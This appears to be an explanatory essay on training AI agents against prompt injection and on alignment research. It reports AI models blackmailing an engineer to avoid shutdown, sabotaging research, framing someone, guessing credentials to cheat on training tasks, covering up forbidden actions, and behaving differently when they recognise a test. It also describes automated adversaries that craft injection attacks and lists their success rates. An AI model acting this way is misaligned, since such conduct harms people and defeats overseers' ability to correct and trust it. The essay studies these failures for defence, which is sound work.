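OpenAI's browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. To find its weaknesses, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another language model as an adversary. The adversary drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The adversary can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final attack. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't read the agent's reasoning.

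Reinforcement learning suits the search because many harmful tasks take a long series of steps and the adversary learns only at the end whether it succeeded. OpenAI reports that the adversary could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that human testers had not found and outside reports had not described.

OpenAI then trains the agent against the adversary, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed, and the search continues against the updated agent. This is the max-min training described earlier, continued after release. Records of the attacks also help the company improve the safeguards around the model. It can also add tactics observed in real attacks to the cycle.

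By December 2025, OpenAI had retrained the agent through one pass of the cycle and released it to all users of the browser. The company's account is evidence that the cycle finds new failures quickly. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so the account is not evidence that the retrained agent resists new attacks. OpenAI also strengthened other safeguards in the same update, so even a measured improvement could have come from those. It expects to repeat the cycle for years and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

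### Attack success before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further adversarial training with an automated adversary called GPT-Red. Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have had a 98% chance of at least one success before the training and a 19% chance after it. With 1,000 tries, the chance after training would still be 88%.

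The table compares this result with several from Anthropic. Its figures exclude the effect of the company's special safeguards against injection. Shade is an automated adversary from Gray Swan.

| Test | Attack success, earlier model | Attack success, later model | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, OpenAI | 3.77% | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-Red, also used in training |
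| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 6.5% (Fable 5) | 1.0% (Fable 5.1) | Public competitions aimed at other models |
| Coding, older Shade | 9.70% (Fable 5) | 9.26% (Fable 5.1) | Trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 86.87% (Fable 5) | 56.87% (Fable 5.1) | Trained longer on the same scenarios, with more varied attacks |
| Browser | 6.04% (Fable 5) | 2.64% (Fable 5.1) | Written against Opus 4.7, in environments kept out of training |

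Anthropic does not say that any of its attacks came from a new adversary trained against the finished model. For the hidden-instruction result, OpenAI mentions GPT-Red's own tests but no held-out adversary. OpenAI did use held-out adversaries to test for *jailbreaks*, where the user tries to talk the model into giving harmful help. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against adversaries that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those in its training. This is better evidence of general robustness, but against a different kind of attack from hidden instructions.

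A stronger adversary can reverse a good result. The older version of the Shade adversary had an attack success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger version had a rate of 90.93% and succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact scenario or get 200 unnoticed attempts. But the model was the same in both tests, so the low first rate mostly reflected the adversary's limits.

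New attacks seem to have had a similar effect on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder reported that attack success after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. When Anthropic republished the benchmark with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, the figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. Models still differ widely on this test. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model not made by Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

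The coding results for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because its safeguards pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses in the older Shade test. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the stronger one, and no attack succeeded on any of them. This is encouraging, but the safeguards may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones.

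All these comparisons are between releases that differ in much more than their training against injection. They show that newer models often resist attacks better, but not how much of the gain came from retraining on failures.

Programs outside the model also provide much of the protection. In the browser test, Anthropic added a program that inspects incoming content and another that blocks dangerous actions. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 then fell from 2.64% to zero in 1,100 attempts. As with the household robots, these programs do not change the policy itself.

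### Harmful choices without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody has hidden an instruction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a Claude model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. For example, it might discover that blackmailing an engineer would prevent its own shutdown. The tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

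The researchers first looked for the cause and concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including fiction about AI that turns on people. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

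The researchers then generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Next, they added instructions to produce responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, and removed those instructions before training. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens (short pieces of text). But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations.

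In another dataset, a person, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma. The person asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in the separate audit.

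The subject of the training data was not enough by itself to reduce misbehaviour much. To make the advice, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour fell only from the original 22% to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Training on both lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

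| Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like scenarios, refusals | Three fictional dilemmas | 22% → 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | Three fictional dilemmas | 22% → 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Test-like scenarios | Separate audits | No reduction |
| Ethical advice to people | Three fictional dilemmas | 22% → about 1% |
| Ethical advice to people | Separate audit | Best of the models compared |
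| Constitutional documents and stories | Blackmail scenario | 65% → 19% |

The 65% and the 22% come from different starting models and tests, so the table doesn't show that advice works better than documents.

### How far the training carries

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. He wrote in December that alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

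This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, whose test-like scenarios are an example of such a narrow repair. Training on their better datasets generalized further, but how much further depends on how we measure the distance between the training data and the test. Advice to a person looks very different from a scenario in which the model acts alone with tools, but the moral question is nearly the same, because the person in the advice data could also reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The stories are further from the test in subject, and training on them left the blackmail rate at 19%.

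The researchers also used the three dilemmas to compare many versions of their datasets. They never trained their best models on those dilemmas, but choosing datasets by their results on the dilemmas can still fit a model to the test. The separate audit is therefore stronger evidence, although Anthropic designed and ran it too.

Two other studies by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme help explain the disagreement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Benchmarks already measure these faults well, so the result is weak evidence about faults nobody has defined. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and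 colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave, so one model can learn a general principle from the same examples that lead another to learn something else.

Lindsey's judgement is less precise than a controlled experiment, but it covers newer models. He mentions recent cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so these methods have not prevented all serious misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect them to, and warn, for instance, that the methods may not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

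Some of Fable 5.1's training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and Anthropic found related cheating in tasks outside the training set. The company removed the faulty tasks from future training. Bad behavior learned in training can evidently carry over to other tasks, so developers need to check training tasks for mistakes in how they give rewards before retraining an agent on them.

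### What differs from control agents

With a control agent, a tester can set a limit on the disturbance, such as 10% of a meter reading, and search within it. Text has no comparable measure of size, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting a whole page may not change what it means. This makes the worst case over all permitted disturbances hard to define, let alone find. The Shade results support the concern that a longer and more varied search keeps finding attacks. But repairs can fail even when the possible disturbances are limited, as KataGo lost to new adversaries that could make only legal moves.

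Attackers can also change their methods after a release, and OpenAI expects them to. Its own simulated adversary found new strategies, which shows that some had remained undiscovered. OpenAI's account includes no figures on how real attackers reacted to the update, so the evidence for adaptation comes mainly from simulated attackers.

The third difference is that a language model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. There is good evidence that models recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). For three earlier models, the figures were 32% to 36%. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic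 gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A safety score could therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

Tests built from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour it missed, so developers should also compare the models' actions.
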